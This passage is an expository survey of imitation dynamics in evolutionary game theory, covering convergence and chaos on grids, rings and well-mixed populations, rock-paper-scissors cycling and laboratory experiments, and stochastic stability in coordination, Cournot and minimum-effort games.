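In subcritical chaos, changing a few sites usually makes no lasting difference, but a larger disturbance does. A test that changes only a few sites would therefore wrongly classify such a game as orderly.

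The boundaries between the regimes are close to straight lines on the map. Aydogmus derives them by finding where the highest-earning cooperator and defector near the edge of a small pattern earn the same payoff. For example, a lone defector in a field of cooperators earns 4T, while the cooperators next to it can see others earning 4R. These payoffs are equal when T = R, and the defector spreads when T > R.

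The initial mix of strategies also matters because it determines which small patterns are common. Aydogmus started 50 × 50 lattices with 20%, 50% and 80% cooperators. A band of chaotic behavior through much of the snowdrift and stag-hunt regions appeared only at 50%.

These stag hunts can be chaotic even though they are coordination games. A defector earns T, which is positive, against a cooperator and nothing against another defector, so the agents are not opponent-coordinating and the argument from the sorted list doesn't apply.

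The link between the Derrida slope and the stability of patterns is exact only when all sites start with the same strategy. For random starts, Aydogmus treats the lattice as a patchwork of small regular patterns. The resulting lines are approximate but agree well with the simulations. The map does not describe agents who take turns updating.

### Copying a random neighbour on a grid

Chen and Yu (2023), in *Convergence Analysis and Strategy Control of Evolutionary Games with Imitation Rule*, proved that imitators in a prisoner's dilemma on a grid eventually settle when each observes one random neighbour at a time. The grid is toroidal, meaning its opposite edges join, so every agent has exactly four neighbours. All agents revise at once. If the neighbour an agent observes earned more, the agent copies it with a probability that never falls below some fixed positive number. This rule covers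 proportional imitation as well as agents who always copy the observed neighbour if it earned more.

With probability one, the population reaches a state that never changes, whatever the starting strategies. If both strategies are still in use in that state, any two neighbours with different strategies must earn the same amount. Most payoffs rule out such ties, so the population usually reaches consensus.

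Chen and Yu's proof replaces chance with a controller who chooses which neighbour each agent looks at. They show that the controller can bring the network to rest from any starting state within a bounded number of rounds. Random choices will eventually match the controller's, as in the proof by Sakhaei and colleagues for coordinating networks.

The theorem doesn't contradict the endless patterns on Nowak and May's lattice, where agents always copy the best of all their neighbours, without randomness. It also gives no useful limit on how long settling takes, so cooperators and defectors may coexist for as long as anyone runs a simulation, even though they are certain to settle eventually.

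For the snowdrift game, Chen and Yu prove that play settles under two conditions, R + S < T + P and 4S < T + 3P. The second means that a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors around it, so cooperation can't spread from it. In the standard version of the game, clearing the drift is worth b to each driver and costs c in total, which two cooperators share. Both conditions then hold if b is less than 4c/3. Simulations suggest this limit is nearly exact.

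In a stag hunt with R + S > 2T, four cooperators in a square are enough to lead everyone to cooperate. Chen and Yu do not establish exactly which payoffs guarantee that a grid settles from every starting state.

The paper also examines how many agents with fixed strategies it takes to control the rest. In some games, including prisoner's dilemmas, one permanent defector eventually turns the whole grid to defection. Turning it to cooperation takes at least four permanent cooperators.

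### Proportional imitation on rings

On a ring, we can say which consensus the agents reach and roughly how fast. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* covers simultaneous proportional imitation with R = 1 and P = 0. The copying probability is the payoff gap divided by Φ = m(max{T, 1} − min{S, 0}), where m is the larger of the two agents' neighbour counts. On a ring m = 2, and on a complete graph of n agents m = n − 1.

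Most of the outcome depends on what happens where a block of cooperators meets a block of defectors. The cooperator at the border earns 1 + S and the defector earns T, so the block with the higher value grows. A lone defector between cooperators is a special case because it earns 2T. If each agent starts as a cooperator with some fixed probability between 0 and 1, a large ring is very likely to end as follows:

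| Payoffs | Outcome | Number of rounds grows at most in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| T > 1 + S | All defect | log n |
| (1 + S)/2 < T < 1 + S | All cooperate | n |
| T < (1 + S)/2 | All cooperate | log n |
| T equal to 1 + S or (1 + S)/2 | Both strategies remain, at rest | log n |

Every prisoner's dilemma falls in the top row, so clustering doesn't save cooperators on a ring.

With the payoffs in the second row, the ring of five agents cycled for ever under highest-earner imitation, but it reaches full cooperation under simultaneous proportional imitation. When two adjacent defectors remain, each has a 1 in 16 chance of switching in the next round. If both switch in the same round, no defector is left to copy. Starting from one defector, the ring takes about 370 rounds on average to reach full cooperation.

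If the same proportional imitators take turns updating, they can't reach full cooperation. When one of two adjacent defectors switches, the other becomes a lone defector earning 2.4. It has no reason to change, because its neighbours earn only 1.5. They will sometimes copy it, so the ring never settles. Taking turns had the opposite effect on Huberman and Glance's lattice, where it made the population settle.

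Small rings can also end differently from large ones. In simulations with 100 agents and 10% cooperators at the start, some games in which the theorem predicts full cooperation ended in full defection about 40% of the time. In those games lone cooperators die out, and a block may need two or even four adjacent cooperators to survive. A random start with so few cooperators often contains no such block. With 25% cooperators at the start, more than 98% of runs reached cooperation.

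### Proportional imitation on complete graphs

On a complete graph, players who update simultaneously by proportional imitation quickly reach full defection in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, they quickly reach either full cooperation or full defection, depending on the initial share of cooperators.

In snowdrift, the number of cooperators quickly approaches the value at which both strategies pay the same,

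$$\frac{nS-1}{S+T-1}.$$

If this is a whole number, such as 49 for 100 agents with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, the population soon settles there. Otherwise, the population stays near it for a time that grows exponentially with n and then reaches consensus.

Consensus is possible here only because several agents can switch in the same round. Unlike proportional imitators who take turns, those who update simultaneously can overshoot the equilibrium by more than one agent, and there is a tiny chance that all the remaining users of one strategy abandon it together. In a large population, this is so unlikely that no one would observe a difference between the two kinds of timing within a human lifetime.

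### How large steps produce chaos

If a well-mixed population is very large, the randomness in each round averages out, but simultaneous updating still moves the shares in jumps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, studied how the size of these jumps affects an anticoordination game. When a share x of the population uses A, A pays $\gamma_A(1-x)$ and B pays $\gamma_B x$. If the two constants add up to 1, the equilibrium share is $p = \gamma_A$, and proportional imitation gives

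$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \delta\,x_t(1-x_t)(x_t-p).$$

The step size δ determines how many agents switch before payoffs are updated. When δ is very small, the share follows the replicator equation and approaches p smoothly. Close to p, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about

$$1-\delta p(1-p).$$

If the multiplier is between 0 and 1, the share moves steadily closer to the equilibrium. If it is between −1 and 0, the share overshoots the equilibrium, but by less each time. If it is below −1, which happens when δ > 2/[p(1 − p)], each overshoot is larger than the last, so the share moves away from the equilibrium.

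With p = ½, the limit is δ = 8. At δ = 10 the multiplier is −1.5, and from almost any mixed start, the share of the population using A ends up alternating between 27.6% and 72.4%. At each step, about 62% of the agents using the more common strategy switch to the other one.

Even larger steps can lead to longer cycles and then to chaos. With p = 0.45, the equilibrium becomes unstable at about δ = 8.1. (The paper's diagram caption gives 22/9 because of an arithmetic error.) The cycle's length doubles again at about 10.5, and a cycle of three steps appears at about 12.5. Above about 13.2, the formula could give shares below 0 or above 1, so the model no longer makes sense.

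This upper limit on δ keeps some games stable. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove the following:

| Equilibrium share p | Effect of larger steps |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 or above 2/3 | The population converges at every permitted step size |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | The equilibrium becomes unstable |
| Between about 0.444 and 0.556 | The equilibrium becomes unstable, and chaos follows at still larger steps |

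Chaos here means, following Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close and then separate again, infinitely often. Even so, most starting points may lead to a regular cycle.

Agents who each look at one other agent per round can't take steps this large. Such an agent copies with probability δ times the payoff gap, and this probability can't exceed 1. With p = ½ the gap can reach ½, so δ can be at most 2, far below the limit of 8. For any other p, the largest allowed δ is even smaller. This explains why simultaneous proportional imitators on a complete graph approach equilibrium without wild swings. For larger steps, agents must react more strongly, for example because they get several chances to switch before they see new payoffs.

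Copying can be unstable with one contact per round if each agent looks at one random other and always copies it when the other earns more. In a very large population with p = ½, a share x of A becomes x² in the next round if x is above ½, and 1 − (1 − x)² if it is below. Starting from 60%, the share goes to 36%, 59%, 35%, then 58%, and never repeats exactly. Each round multiplies a small difference between two starting shares by about 2x above ½ and by about 2(1 − x) below it. Both factors are greater than 1, so no cycle can be stable.

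Models that lead to the same replicator equation can behave very differently when their steps are large. In a biological model where each strategy's users multiply according to their payoff, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show that the population converges at every step size. The multiplier near equilibrium is 1/[1 + δp(1 − p)], which is always between 0 and 1, so the share never overshoots. Under exponential weights, a standard learning algorithm, large enough steps always lead to chaos, except when $\gamma_A = \gamma_B$, in which case the population alternates between two shares.

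Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, extended the result to continuous copying rules under which the net flow between two strategies is towards the one with the higher payoff. Every such rule can produce chaos in anticoordination games when the two gains from differing are close enough to each other and the steps are large enough. For games with less equal gains, including those in which ordinary proportional imitation always converges, they constructed a modified version that is chaotic.

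## Does imitation cycle in rock-paper-scissors?

In a large well-mixed population, imitators playing rock-paper-scissors cycle through the three strategies, although the cycles fade with some payoffs. In a finite population, chance can end the cycling by eliminating strategies. Agents who copy gradually on a network have tended to reach consensus instead of cycling.

Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors. A tie pays 0, a loss −1 and a win 1 + a, where a is above −1 so that winning is better than tying:

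| | Opponent uses rock | Opponent uses paper | Opponent uses scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses rock | 0 | −1 | 1 + a |
| Agent uses paper | 1 + a | 0 | −1 |
| Agent uses scissors | −1 | 1 + a | 0 |

When a = 0, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. The winner gains more than the loser loses when a is positive, and less when a is negative.

### Orbits and spirals

Let x, y and z be the shares of players choosing rock, paper and scissors. When rock is common, paper earns the most and spreads. Scissors then earns the most, followed by rock again. The replicator equation, which gives the average motion under proportional imitation, shows whether these swings grow or shrink. With a suitable unit of time, each share's growth rate equals that strategy's payoff minus the average payoff.

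The product xyz grows at the sum of the three growth rates. The three payoffs add up to a, and the average payoff is a(xy + yz + zx), so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(xyz) = a - 3a(xy+yz+zx) = \frac{a}{2}\bigl[(x-y)^2+(y-z)^2+(z-x)^2\bigr].$$

The product is largest when the shares are equal and zero when a strategy is missing. The term in square brackets is never negative, so the sign of a determines what happens to any population that starts with all three strategies in unequal shares:

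- If a = 0, the product stays constant and the population follows a closed orbit. From 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, each share keeps swinging between 19% and 50%.
- If a > 0, the product rises and the population spirals in to equal shares.
- If a < 0, the product falls and the population spirals outwards. Each strategy in turn takes over almost everyone, and each turn lasts longer because the next strategy starts from a smaller share.

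Orbits close only in the limit as the step size goes to zero. If a = 0 and all agents revise at once with step size δ, each strategy's share is multiplied by 1 + δu, where u is its payoff. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the product of the three factors is below 1 and the population spirals outwards, however small δ is. A slightly positive a may not prevent this. When a = 0.1, the population spirals inwards near the centre only if δ is below about 0.09, but δ can be as high as 0.48 when each agent looks at one other agent per round.

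Under highest-earner imitation in a well-mixed population with one payoff matrix, every revising agent adopts the strategy that currently earns the most. As that strategy spreads, its users meet one another more often and tie, which pays 0, so the top payoff moves towards 0. At equal shares every strategy earns a/3, where a is the sum of the payoffs for a win and a loss. If a is positive, the top payoff falls to a/3 and the population reaches equal shares in finite time, but if a = 0, the population approaches equal shares gradually.

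If a is negative, a top payoff of 0 is higher than the a/3 available at equal shares, so the population never reaches the centre. It circles on a triangle where the top payoff is always 0. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) describe such a path for best response in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* and call it the Shapley triangle. When a = −½, each share swings between 1/7 and 4/7, and a full circuit takes about two revisions per agent. These swings don't shrink as the population grows, whereas they do when highest-earner imitators have two strategies.

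### How chance eliminates strategies

A finite population can't follow a closed orbit exactly, because chance decides who meets whom. In *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006) studied a well-mixed population in which two random individuals meet and the loser copies the winner's strategy. Its average motion follows the replicator equation with a = 0.

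Nothing pulls this population back to its old orbit after a random disturbance, so it wanders from orbit to orbit until one strategy disappears. Of the remaining two, the one that beats the other soon takes over.

At first, the average squared distance from equal shares grows in proportion to t/N, where t is time and N is the population size. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that the first strategy disappears after about 0.62N units of time on average, if each individual reacts about once per unit. For a population of 1,000, that is about 620 units, which allows fewer than 60 circuits because each takes about 11 units near the centre and longer further out. In simulations with 100, 200 and 500 individuals, the chance of extinction depended only on t/N, as the theory predicts.

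This wait is much shorter than in the earlier anticoordination games, where the population kept returning to a stable mixture and the wait was exponentially long. A positive a also pulls the population inwards, so the wait should again be exponentially long. If a is negative, the population is pushed outwards and the wait should grow only with the logarithm of N.

### How local contact can preserve all three

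Biologists have observed rock-paper-scissors competition among three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produces a poison, one resists it and one is vulnerable to it. The poisoner kills the vulnerable strain, which outgrows the resistant one, which in turn outgrows the poisoner because making poison slows growth. Only one strain survived in a well-mixed flask, but all three persisted on a Petri dish, where bacteria interact only with those nearby.

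Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, simulated this kind of competition on square lattices. An individual can kill a neighbour it beats, leaving an empty site, or reproduce into an adjacent empty site. It can also swap places with a neighbour or move to an empty site. Each type spreads at the expense of the one it beats, though this isn't literally copying, since sites can be empty. If everyone could meet everyone else, the shares would spiral outwards, as they do in the replicator equation when a is negative.

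When individuals rarely move, the three types form rotating spirals and chase one another across the lattice indefinitely. More frequent movement makes the spirals larger. Mobility is M = 2ε/N, where ε is the rate of swaps and moves and N is the number of sites. It is proportional to the share of the lattice that an individual typically explores per unit of time.

The distance between successive arms of a spiral grows with the square root of M. It is 21% of the lattice's width at M = 0.00003 and 65% at M = 0.0003. At about M = 0.00045 it reaches 80%, the spirals no longer fit, and one type takes over. This threshold applies when killing and reproduction happen at equal rates. As the lattice grows, the chance of extinction within a time proportional to N approaches zero below the threshold and one above it.

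Because M is measured relative to lattice size, larger populations can tolerate more movement. The threshold corresponds to a rate ε of about 9 on a 200 × 200 lattice and about 36 on a 400 × 400 one. The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) notes that the structure of the interaction network also affects whether all the types survive.

### Crime and inspection

Two populations can cycle in the same way, even if each has only two strategies. In the inspection game of *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, a citizen who commits a crime gains g but also loses p > g if inspected. Inspecting costs k and earns a reward r > k if the citizen is a criminal. Obeying the law and not inspecting both earn 0. When crime is common, inspection spreads and crime falls. Inspecting then earns less on average than not inspecting, so inspection declines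 and crime rises again.

Agents use proportional imitation within their own population, comparing the results of single encounters. Let x be the share of citizens who commit crimes, y the share of inspectors who inspect, and α the number of inspectors per citizen. In infinite populations, the quantity

$$x^{k}(1-x)^{r-k}\,y^{\alpha g}(1-y)^{\alpha(p-g)}$$

stays constant, like xyz in rock-paper-scissors when a = 0. The populations follow a closed orbit around a crime rate of k/r and an inspection rate of g/p. Over a full circuit the average crime rate is exactly k/r, so a harsher penalty doesn't lower it. (The paper calls these orbits stable limit cycles, but nothing draws the populations back to an orbit they have left.)

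In finite populations, chance ends the cycle, and the size of the penalty affects whether crime dies out or takes over. The researchers ran 100,000 simulations of 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors for each combination of payoffs. At the start, half of the citizens committed crimes and half of the inspectors inspected. For a fixed gain from crime, crime almost always died out when the penalty was either very large or barely larger than the gain. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

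With a very large penalty, the orbit passes so close to zero crime that a small random change can eliminate the last criminals. With a light penalty, it passes close to the point where every inspector inspects. Once the last idle inspector has switched, crime becomes unprofitable and gradually disappears. The inspectors could then save k by not inspecting, but there is no idle inspector left to copy.

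If inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the outcome depends mainly on the initial crime rate. Crime dies out if that rate is above k/r, because all the inspectors soon inspect. If it is below k/r, they all stop inspecting, and every citizen eventually becomes a criminal, even if few were at first.

### Gradual copying on a network

Gradual imitation has a different effect because agents average strategies instead of adopting them whole. Griffin and colleagues used the same payoff matrix and started the agents with random mixed strategies. When a = 0, every run reached consensus. When a was positive or negative, the agents did not reach consensus, but their strategies still converged to fixed values, so these runs aren't evidence of cycling.

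The paper doesn't give the number of runs. Griffin and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when a = 0, almost every starting state leads to consensus on any connected network, and that this also holds for similar games with a larger odd number of strategies.

The value of a probably matters because an agent's payoffs add up over its links. Two neighbours with the same mixed strategy (x, y, z) each earn a(xy + yz + zx) from playing each other. When a = 0, this payoff is zero, so the number of links matters less as neighbours become more alike. When a is positive, each such link raises an agent's total, and agents with many links can lead different parts of the network towards different strategies, as two members of the karate club did in the prisoner's dilemma. When a is negative, each such link lowers the total, so agents with few links have the advantage.

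The consensus can be an unequal mixture, because any mixture that all the agents share is a resting point, as in the earlier games.

Some starting states stay fixed without consensus. In a triangle of three agents who play rock, paper and scissors, for example, each beats one neighbour and loses to the other, so all three earn the same. More generally, Griffin and colleagues note that when a = 0 a network can stay fixed if each agent has equal numbers of neighbours playing the two strategies it doesn't use. Every agent then earns 0, however many links it has. Such a state also stays fixed under proportional imitation, and under highest-earner imitation if agents keep their strategies in a tie. Random mixed strategies would almost never produce it.

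### How to exploit an imitator

A single imitator can lose heavily in rock-paper-scissors to an opponent who understands its rule. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, considered a repeated game between two players, one of whom copies the other's last move whenever that move earned more than its own. The opponent knows this rule and the imitator's first move, so it can always play the strategy that beats the imitator's next one:

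| Round | Imitator plays | Opponent plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock |
| 4 | Rock | Paper |

The opponent wins every round, and its lead grows by 2 + a each time. After 100 rounds with a = 0, it is 200 points ahead.

Duersch and colleagues proved that, in a symmetric game with finitely many strategies, such a lead can grow without limit only if the game contains a version of rock-paper-scissors, meaning a set of strategies in which each one earns less than some other member when the two meet. If the imitator starts inside such a set, the opponent can keep winning forever.

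The proof rests on what the imitator does after each round:

1. The opponent never needs to lose a round. The imitator doesn't copy a loser, so the opponent could have matched the imitator's move instead and tied, with the same effect on later rounds.
2. After each win, the imitator adopts the winning strategy. To win again, the opponent needs a strategy that beats that one.
3. There are only finitely many strategies, so an endless series of wins must return to an earlier one. The winning strategies then form a loop in which each beats the one before.

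A game with two strategies has no such loop, because if A earns more than B when they meet, B can't also earn more than A. The opponent can beat the imitator only once, after which the imitator copies the winning strategy and keeps it.

In one version of chicken, each driver earns 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver earns 4 and the other earns 1. An opponent can gain a lead of 3 by going straight against a swerving imitator, but the imitator then goes straight forever, so the lead can't grow. Both players can still do badly, because if the opponent also keeps going straight, each earns 0 in every later round instead of the 3 they would each earn if both swerved.

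The idea for the theorem came from an earlier experiment in which people played against computer programs in a game between two competing firms. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that copied the more successful player.

### Cycles in the laboratory

People do cycle in rock-paper-scissors, but the experiments don't show that they do it by imitating. Cason and colleagues ran 11 sessions with groups of eight students. Each player's points depended on how their strategy performed against the group's average strategy. In one game, a win added five times as many points as a loss took away, relative to a tie, so theory predicts that cycles fade. In another, a loss took away five times as many points as a win added, so theory predicts that cycles persist. Both games have the same Nash equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors.

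Players chose pure or mixed strategies on a triangular heat map, whose colours showed what each strategy would earn against the group's current average. Each period lasted three minutes. In some periods, players could adjust their strategies continuously, while in others everyone's choices took effect together every nine seconds.

With continuous adjustment, the groups cycled in the predicted direction in both games. When the researchers reversed which strategy beat which, the cycles reversed too. The cycles were larger in the game where theory predicted they would persist, but they didn't disappear in the other game. Even in later periods of that other game, the groups typically stayed about 0.1 away from the equilibrium shares. When players in that game could change strategy instantly, their group crossed a fixed line about 24 times per period in the predicted direction and about 6 times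 in the opposite direction.

Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles when players chose simultaneously in the game where cycles should fade. But *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mistakes in the method of counting cycles and reports significant cycles in all the treatments with simultaneous choices.

Cason and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy that used the matrix at the start of this section with a = −0.9, 0 and 2. In 30 sessions, groups of eight played 100 rounds, and Hoffman and colleagues reported no cycles. On average, players chose the three moves about equally often, but with a = −0.9 the shares typically strayed further from equal than chance would explain.

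Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found weak but persistent cycles even when players revised their moves at the same time. They divided 360 students into 60 groups of six, and each group played 300 rounds in randomly matched pairs. After each round, players saw only their own result and their opponent's move. The researchers used five payoffs for a win, which correspond to the values of a below. They excluded one group in which players rarely changed their moves.

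| a | Circuits per 100 rounds | Predicted from players' responses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 98 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The average rate of cycling was significantly above zero for every value of a, and slightly higher in the second half of the game than in the first. The cycles continued even for the last three values, where the replicator equation predicts an inward spiral. The relationship between a and the rate of cycling was not statistically significant. Overall, players chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, so the cycles don't show up in the averages.

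Imitation probably doesn't explain the cycles in either experiment. Cason and colleagues gave players a heat map showing which mixtures would earn the most, so they didn't need to copy anyone. Players saw the group's average strategy and earnings, but not each individual's. In the game where cycles should persist, the replicator equation predicts that they widen until they reach the edges, but the observed cycles were smaller than even the Shapley triangle. Cason and colleagues conclude that a noisy form of best response fits better. The size of the cycles alone doesn't rule out highest-earner imitation, which produces the same triangle as exact best response.

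In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, losing players could copy the opponent who had just beaten them, for example by switching from rock to paper after losing to paper. But when a was 0 or more, losers most often switched to the move that would have beaten their opponent, which in this example is scissors. Winners tended to repeat their move.

The predictions in the table come from a model in which players stay or switch with probabilities that depend on whether they won, tied or lost. Wang and colleagues measured these probabilities in the experiment and added no other parameters. The model fits well, but its probabilities come from the same games whose cycles it predicts. The review *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019) also cautions that the model describes players' responses without explaining how they learned them.

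In the model, a group can cycle even if players who switch are equally likely to choose either of the other moves, as long as winners are more likely than losers to keep their move. When rock is slightly more common than the other moves, paper players win more often, so they are more likely to keep paper, while scissors players lose more often and are more likely to switch. Paper therefore gains on scissors, and the group moves from rock towards paper without anyone copying a winner.

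## Which consensus is reached when agents sometimes make mistakes?

When imitators occasionally make mistakes, the population spends most of its time at the consensus that mistakes are least likely to overturn. That consensus often doesn't give the highest payoff, and among competing firms it isn't necessarily a Nash equilibrium.

Without mistakes, every consensus is permanent. Suppose a revising agent has a small probability ε of ignoring the copying rule and picking a strategy at random. The right series of errors can then move the population out of any consensus. In the long run, the population spends a fixed share of its time in each state, and that share doesn't depend on where it started.

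A state is stochastically stable if the fraction of time spent in it doesn't shrink to zero as the probability of a mistake, ε, does. *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* credits the concept to Foster and Young (1990).

### Counting errors

To find the stochastically stable consensus in a two-strategy coordination game, count how many errors it takes to leave each one. Take a well-mixed population of ten highest-earner imitators who revise one at a time and play the earlier coordination game with R = 10, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 7. If k agents use A, each A-user earns 10k and each B-user earns 70 + k, self-play included:

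| Users of A | A-user earns | B-user earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 70 |
| 7 | 70 | 77 |
| 8 | 80 | 78 |
| 10 | 100 | – |

A earns more than B when at least eight agents use A, and B earns more otherwise. Three errors are therefore enough to leave consensus on A, but leaving consensus on B takes eight. For small ε, the population leaves A at a rate proportional to ε³ and B at a rate proportional to ε⁸. It spends nearly all its time at B, where everyone earns 70 instead of the 100 they would earn at A.

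If e = ε/2 is the chance that a revising agent picks the wrong strategy, the population spends exactly

$$\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{8-3}$$

times as long at consensus on B as at consensus on A. With e = 1%, that is about 9.5 billion times as long.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) developed this kind of analysis. In its model, agents settle on the risk-dominant strategy, the one that earns more on average against an opponent equally likely to use either strategy. Here that would be B, which would earn 7.5 on average, compared with 5 for A.

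The result depends on how agents meet. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, let agents meet at random and judge each strategy by the average its users actually earned. The consensus with the higher payoff then wins. To see why, suppose 100 agents meet in random pairs and play the same game:

- **Leaving B takes two errors.** If two agents switch to A by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 10 each while everyone else earns 7.
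- **Leaving A takes 17 errors.** B-users earn at most 8, so they can get ahead only if the average among A-users falls below 8. This requires at least 17 A-users to meet a B-user and earn nothing.

If everyone played everyone instead, it would take 78 errors to leave B and 23 to leave A.

The count also assumes that errors are about equally likely everywhere. If users of one strategy make mistakes half as often as users of the other, the favoured consensus stays the same when errors are rare enough, but a much larger difference can change it. In the ten-agent example, if B-users err once in 100 turns and A-users once in a million, three errors by A-users are less likely than eight by B-users, so the population spends about 100 times as long at A as at B. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, cite a general result of this kind by Bergin and Lipman, in which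 the ratio of the error rates tends to zero or infinity.

### Is the wait too long to matter?

A common objection to stochastic stability is that the population may take far too long to reach the favoured consensus. The errors needed to reach it have to come close together, because an agent usually corrects a mistake on its next turn.

With e = 1%, the ten agents take about 31,000 turns on average to start moving away from A, or about 3,100 turns each. That may be reasonable for a computer program, but it is a long time for people. Leaving B takes about 290 trillion turns. With 100 agents, leaving A takes 23 errors and about 4 × 10²⁴ turns, which is about 90,000 times the age of the universe if every agent revises once a second.

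For a large well-mixed population playing this game, the starting state therefore matters much more than which consensus is stochastically stable. The problem resembles the exponential waits in the earlier potential games. It is much less serious in games where one or two errors are enough to move the population to another consensus, regardless of population size.

### Firms that copy the most profitable rival

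In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. At the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, no firm can raise its profit by changing its own output. At the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome, each firm produces the amount that would maximise its profit if its output did not affect the price. Output is higher and profits are lower than at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium.

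Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that identical firms that copy the most profitable firm, with rare errors, end up at the competitive output. For example, suppose two firms have a cost of 3 per unit and the price is 15 minus total output:

| Firm 1 produces | Firm 2 produces | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
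| 4 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The Cournot–Nash output is 4 per firm. If firm 1 produces 6 by mistake, its profit falls from 16 to 12, but firm 2's falls from 16 to 8. Firm 1 now earns more than firm 2, so firm 2 copies it and both profits fall to zero.

An error in the other direction doesn't last. If firm 1 cuts its output from 6 to 4, its profit rises from 0 to 8, but firm 2's rises to 12. Firm 1 sees that firm 2 earns more and goes back to 6.

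The same comparison works from any shared output. When the price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more, and when it is below cost, the firm that produces less loses less. A firm that alone switches to 6 therefore always ends up ahead, and a firm that alone switches away from 6 always ends up behind. One error can also move the firms away from the most profitable shared output, 3 each.

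*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to other games in which raising one's own action becomes less attractive as the total of everyone's actions rises. With a shared resource such as a fishery, for example, imitators increase their fishing beyond the Nash equilibrium level, until it earns them no more than their other options. Schipper notes that convergence is fairly fast because one suitable error is enough.

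The theorem requires the firms to have identical costs. Suppose firm 1's unit cost is 2.9 instead of 3, and both firms produce 6. If firm 1 cuts its output to 5.9, the price rises to 3.1. Firm 1 earns 1.18 and firm 2 earns 0.60, so firm 2 copies the cut and both firms move away from the competitive output. Firm 1 earns more because its cost is lower, but firm 2 attributes the difference to output.

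Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that if firms' costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount occurs some fraction of the time in the long run. The competitive output still predicted their experimental results well, so this sensitivity to cost differences may matter less in practice.

### Teams that depend on their weakest member

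Sometimes a group does only as well as its least careful member, as when one faulty subroutine crashes a whole program. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures*, study such minimum-effort games on networks. Agent i chooses an effort level $e_i$ and earns

$$u_i = \min_{j \in N_i \cup \{i\}} e_j - \delta e_i,$$

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the cost of effort. The first term is the lowest effort among the agent and its neighbours. Any effort level that everyone shares is a Nash equilibrium, and everyone is better off when the shared level is higher.

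If agents see only the neighbours they play with, consensus on the lowest effort is the only stochastically stable state, whatever the network. Suppose effort can be 1 or 2 and δ = ½. When everyone chooses 2, each agent earns 1. If one agent switches to 1 by mistake, it earns ½ and its neighbours earn 0, so it sees nobody earning more and never switches back to 2.

The neighbours may keep their effort at 2 if they can see someone further away who still earns 1. But any later mistake is just as permanent, so single mistakes, however far apart in time, can eventually lower the whole network's effort to 1. By contrast, an agent that raises its effort alone earns 0 while its neighbours earn ½, so it soon copies them and returns to 1.

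Best responders do no better, because their best response is always to match the lowest effort among their neighbours. A single mistaken drop in effort can therefore spread through a connected network without any further errors.

High effort has a better chance if agents can also see people they don't play with, for example through an award for the best employee. An agent that slips can then see others who still earn 1, and it copies them. Two counts determine which consensus wins:

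- **Errors needed to leave the lowest effort.** An agent and all its neighbours must switch to a higher effort. That agent then earns more than anyone at the lowest effort, and others copy it. The number of errors is the size of the smallest neighbourhood, including the agent at its centre.
- **Errors needed to leave the highest effort.** The errors must reach every neighbourhood. If any agent and all its neighbours still choose the highest effort, that agent earns the most and the others eventually return to its strategy.

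Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer compare two ways to organise nine people:

| Network | Errors to leave lowest effort | Errors to leave highest effort | Long-run effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager linked to eight others | 2 | 1 | Lowest |
| One manager linked to four others, each linked to one more person | 2 | 4 | Highest |

A single mistake by the manager lowers everyone's payoff in the first network, whereas in the second the same effect requires a separate mistake in each of the four branches.

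Agents don't need to see the whole network, as long as each can see everything that happens in the neighbourhoods of certain contacts and a chain of contacts connects everyone. The result covers highest-earner imitation and a version of proportional imitation in which agents judge each strategy by the best payoff they have seen it earn.

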